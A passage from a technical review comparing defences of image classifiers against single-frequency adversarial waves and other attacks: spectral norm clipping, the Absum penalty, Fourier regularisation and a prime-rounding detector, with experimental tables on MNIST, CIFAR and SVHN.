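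Kanai and colleagues used ResNet-18 for the colour images. Its batch normalisation rescales the output of each convolution, so halving all of a convolution's weights would change almost nothing. Clipping still has an effect because it lowers only the largest gains, so the layer responds more evenly to different patterns. Their network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has no batch normalisation, and a low limit weakened its training signal enough to reduce accuracy. The best limit on those datasets was 10, the loosest they tried.

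The main drawback of clipping is the amount of computation it requires. Even with the fast method of Sedghi and colleagues, one round takes on the order of 300 million operations for a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 grid. A penalty on the weights of that layer's 3-by-3 filters takes about 37,000, whatever the image size. Kanai and colleagues clipped only once every 100 training steps, but an epoch of ResNet-18 training still took about ten times as long with SNC as with Absum. They could not measure SNC's running time on images wider than 256 pixels.

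### Why an L1 penalty restricts the filters too much

A cheaper approach is to add a penalty on the filter weights to the training error. The gain at any frequency is the magnitude of a sum in which each weight is multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1. It therefore cannot exceed the sum of the absolute weights,

Σ|K(p, q)|,

which is the quantity that an L1 penalty reduces. A strong enough L1 penalty limits the gain at every frequency without calculating any of them.

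This limit, the sum of the filter's absolute weights, can be much higher than the real gain. For the 3-by-3 filter with rows (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1), (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1), the limit is 1.7, but no wave has a gain above 0.9. The more serious problem is that the L1 penalty is zero only for a filter of zeros, so a strong penalty removes useful responses along with harmful ones. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, has the same problem. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply with both penalties once their strength λ exceeded 0.1.

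### Penalising the sum instead

Absum replaces the sum of the absolute weights with the absolute value of their sum. Kanai and colleagues start by asking how large a filter's output can become if no input value exceeds 1 in magnitude. The worst input is 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, which gives Σ|K(p, q)|. But most convolutional layers receive the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so this worst input cannot occur. They therefore use an input of all ones, and the output becomes

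|ΣK(p, q)|.

This argument is more a motivation than a proof. An input of all ones is not always the worst non-negative input. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) maps (1, 1, 1) to 0 but (0, 1, 0) to 2. Also, a perturbation is the difference between two inputs, so it can be negative even when both inputs are ReLU outputs.

The new penalty, Absum, restricts a filter's weights much less than weight decay or an L1 penalty does. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, and requiring them to add up to zero still leaves eight free to vary. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training error still fell to a low level with a strong Absum penalty, but not with strong weight decay or a strong L1 penalty.

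The absolute value has a kink at zero, where it has no single slope, so ordinary gradient descent may not settle there. After each gradient step, the program applies a separate correction called a proximal update. Let s be the sum of a filter's nine weights and η the learning rate:

- If s is greater than 9ηλ, subtract ηλ from every weight.
- If s is less than −9ηλ, add ηλ to every weight.
- Otherwise, subtract s/9 from every weight, which makes the sum exactly zero.

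Kanai and colleagues used η = 0.1 at the start of training on CIFAR-10, and λ = 0.1 gave the best average accuracy under the attack. With these values ηλ is 0.01. The weights of the example filter add up to 0.9, which is more than 0.09, so the first update subtracts 0.01 from each weight and lowers the sum to 0.81. If the gradient steps left the filter alone, the sum would reach zero after ten updates. The rows would then be (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2), (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2). Ten L1 updates of the same size would instead move every weight towards zero by up to 0.1:

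| Filter | Sum of absolute weights | Gain, uniform brightness | Gain, finest vertical stripes | Gain, chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| After ten Absum updates | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| After ten L1 updates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Absum made the filter's weights sum to zero, which removed its response to uniform brightness because the sum of the weights is the gain at frequency zero. But it also raised the gain for the finest stripes by a third, which increased the filter's largest gain. Unlike SNC, Absum therefore does not reliably limit the largest gain.

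Absum could also protect a network by limiting an effect of rectification. When a ReLU rectifies a wave, it creates a constant shift, and little of that shift gets through the next convolution if the weights of each filter add up to nearly zero. Kanai and colleagues do not make this connection, and it would explain only part of the effect in ResNet-18. Skip connections carry a constant shift past the penalised filters, and no convolution follows the last ReLU to remove the shift it creates. Measuring how much the wave changes each channel's average, with and without Absum, would show how much of the shift the penalty blocks.

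### Results against single waves

The table gives accuracy (%) at the most damaging frequency, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. The waves had an ℓ∞ size of 80/255 on the first two datasets and 10/255 on the others.

| Dataset | No penalty | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.5 (99.2) | 86.8 (99.1) | 78.0 (99.2) | 94.8 (99.1) | 91.8 (99.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42.9 (89.4) | 47.6 (87.0) | 58.4 (87.1) | 60.1 (88.5) | 55.4 (87.5) |
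| CIFAR-10 | 11.7 (93.5) | 11.4 (94.7) | 15.6 (93.4) | 53.9 (89.7) | 74.0 (88.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.9 (71.9) | 5.2 (67.1) | 9.8 (71.7) | 16.3 (68.7) | 45.1 (62.8) |
| SVHN | 58.5 (96.2) | 60.4 (96.4) | 57.5 (96.2) | 73.7 (95.9) | 62.9 (95.4) |

On CIFAR-10, Absum raised accuracy under the worst wave by 42 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while SNC raised accuracy under the worst wave by 62 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. Averaged over all frequencies, SNC's accuracy was 85.6%, less than 3 points below its clean accuracy, so most waves had hardly any effect. SNC also far outperformed Absum on CIFAR-100, although its clean accuracy fell by 9 points. Absum did better than SNC on the other three datasets.

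Kanai and colleagues trained one network per setting and chose the settings in the table by average accuracy under the attack, apparently on the same test images. This choice affects the comparison with ordinary penalties. When they instead chose each method's strength to maximize accuracy at the worst frequency, that accuracy was 94.7% for weight decay and 95.3% for Absum on MNIST, and 70.8% and 74.8% on SVHN. So Absum has little or no proven advantage over well-tuned weight decay on these two datasets. On CIFAR-10, weight decay rose only to 20.8% and L1 to 29.8%, still far below Absum's 53.9%.

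The CIFAR-10 result supports the first prediction, because restricting the convolutional layers made the network much less sensitive to waves. Lower gain may not be the only cause, though, since SNC also changed which frequencies the network learned from. When Kanai and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the test images, the SNC network classified 82.1% correctly and the unpenalised network 47.5%. When they kept only the high frequencies, the figures were 12.9% and 28.2%. The SNC network evidently relied on coarse content, as networks do after training with noise, and fine stripes disturb such a network less. Absum had less of this side effect. Its network classified 64.5% correctly without the high frequencies and 28.8% with only those.

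### Results against other attacks

The evidence for the second prediction was much weaker. The hardest test was projected gradient descent (PGD) in a white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 4/255 and no adversarial training, accuracy under this attack was 0.26% with Absum and 0.17% without any penalty.

That Absum network used λ = 10⁻⁷, a penalty a million times weaker than the one that resisted the waves. Kanai and colleagues say that they selected the best strength in every experiment, which would mean that stronger penalties did no better, but they do not give the criterion for this test. Two other results avoid the problem, because they come from the same settings as the wave tests:

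- On MNIST, Absum with λ = 0.01 raised accuracy under the worst wave from 80.5% to 94.8%. Under PGD limited to 0.10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the same setting lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 59.0%.
- On CIFAR-10, SNC with a limit of 0.5 kept accuracy at 74.0% under the worst wave of 10/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was 13.4% at 4/255 and 0.4% at 8/255.

A network can resist every single-frequency wave in the test and still fail against smaller perturbations of other shapes. For example, if a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights, all of magnitude 1 and with random signs, no frequency stands out. A grey wave of amplitude ε typically moves the score by about 39ε, while a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight moves it by 3,072ε. Removing the peaks from a sensitivity map does not protect against this second kind of perturbation.

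Transferred attacks gave the prediction more support. The substitute networks, on which the attacker computes the PGD perturbations, had the same design and training as the targets, apparently including the penalty, but different random starting weights. This makes transfer easy, and it also means that each defence faced a different set of perturbations. The table shows accuracy (%) with perturbations limited to 0.2 on the first two datasets and 4/255 on the others:

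| Dataset | No penalty | Weight decay | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.9 | 48.9 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.7 | 3.5 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 26.3 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 36.6 |
| SVHN | 54.4 | 40.5 | 49.1 | 46.4 |

Kanai and colleagues infer that sensitivity to single waves is one reason adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this well because the defence that worked best against waves also worked best against transferred attacks. SVHN is a counterexample because Absum raised accuracy under the worst wave by 15 points but lowered it under transferred attacks by 5.

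Absum also helped somewhat when combined with adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy under white-box PGD at a limit of 0.30 was 90.8% with Absum and 84.9% without a penalty. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, it was 49.4% with Absum and 48.8% without a penalty, a difference too small to mean much with one training run each.

These experiments suggest that single-frequency sensitivity contributes to some transferred attacks but is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. If it were the main cause, SNC should have done far better against white-box PGD on CIFAR-10. Kanai and colleagues similarly write that the structural sensitivity does not necessarily cause all the vulnerabilities of these networks.

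### Penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies

SNC and Absum act on one layer or filter at a time, but the sensitivity of the whole network also depends on how the layers combine. Krishnamachari and colleagues point out that later layers can, in principle, undo a change to individual filters. Their method, Fourier regularisation, penalises the sensitivity of the complete network, including its ReLUs. It uses the measure from their comparison of normally trained networks, which is the share of the squared gradient in each frequency band, where a band is a ring around frequency zero. During training, the method averages each image's gradient over the three colours, computes the shares, and adds the share outside the desired band, multiplied by a strength λ, to the training error.

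The measure relies on a proof that the Fourier transform of the gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's wave coordinates. The low-frequency version penalises every ring beyond N/6, or about five cycles on a 32-pixel image. Another version rewards an even spread over the rings. All versions need an extra backward pass at every training step.

Krishnamachari and colleagues tested ResNet50 networks with single waves at every frequency, using 1,024 random test images for each. These are the average accuracies (%) for waves with an ℓ2 norm of 4, with clean accuracy in brackets:

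| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.5 (94.9) | 14.9 (76.2) | 77.4 (96.4) |
| Favouring low frequencies | 47.5 (87.1) | 30.0 (62.5) | 91.0 (95.1) |
| Favouring middle frequencies | 54.3 (90.6) | 37.3 (70.7) | 70.9 (93.1) |
| Even spread | 48.7 (87.9) | 14.6 (67.0) | 71.1 (96.4) |

The best band to favour depends on the dataset. Favouring middle frequencies helped most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but did harm on SVHN, where only the low-frequency version improved the average. Raising the penalty strength λ from 0.5 to 1 in the low-frequency version lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 84.6% without changing which frequencies the network was sensitive to.

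These averages do not give the accuracy at the worst frequency, and an attacker who targeted the band that training had favoured could push accuracy far below them. The waves were also considerably stronger than the 10/255 used to test Absum and SNC, so the results can't be compared directly.

The penalty can also fall without the network becoming less sensitive, because it measures shares of sensitivity rather than the total. If the squared gradient is 3 inside the desired band and 1 outside it, the outside share is 25%. Raising the inside value to 19 lowers that share to 5%, but the network remains just as sensitive outside the band and becomes much more sensitive inside it.

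PGD perturbations change with the network's sensitivities, and were concentrated at middle frequencies when the network favoured those. Kanai and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10, where attacks on the SNC network had mostly low frequencies and attacks on networks with weight decay or an L1 penalty had mostly high ones. Changing which frequencies a network is sensitive to therefore changes the best perturbation but does not necessarily make the network harder to fool.

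Neither group tested its defence against single waves on ImageNet. However, Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes, and the version with an even spread raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 88.5%. The loss of accuracy on small images may therefore not occur on larger ones.

### Detecting altered images

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to recognise altered images before anyone relies on their labels. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares two versions of each image. The first is the network's internal representation, and the second is a copy with every pixel value rounded to a neighbouring prime number, up or down according to a secret list of bits. With two decimal places, a value of 0.50 is treated as 50, which lies between the primes 47 and 53, so it becomes 0.47 or 0.53. An attack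 tends to move the internal representation towards images of another class, while the rounded version stays close to more of the images it was originally near. Six numbers measure this mismatch, and a small trained classifier uses them to label the image clean or adversarial.

One of the 13 attacks in their main CIFAR-10 test is a "frequency attack", which they credit to Yin and colleagues. The new detector judged 95.1% of images correctly, while four older detectors scored between 49.7% and 50.0%, no better than guessing. The new detector caught 94.3% of the attacked images. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it also wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones.

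This is weaker evidence about single waves than the attack's name suggests, because Kaul and colleagues define the attack only as noise of strength 0.05 added to an image's Fourier transform. They do not say that the noise has one frequency or that every image receives the same pattern. Independent random noise at all frequencies would be random noise in the pixels. They also tested how well the detector recognises types of attack missing from its training data, but did not include the frequency attack in that test.

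If an attacker adds the same wave to many images, the operator of an online classifier could also look for it by averaging them. The wave would stay at full strength, while the photographs' own waves at that frequency would partly cancel because their phases differ. With random phases, averaging 400 images would weaken the photographs' waves about twentyfold. The attacker could avoid this by shifting the added wave from one image to the next, provided that the network reacts about equally to all phases.
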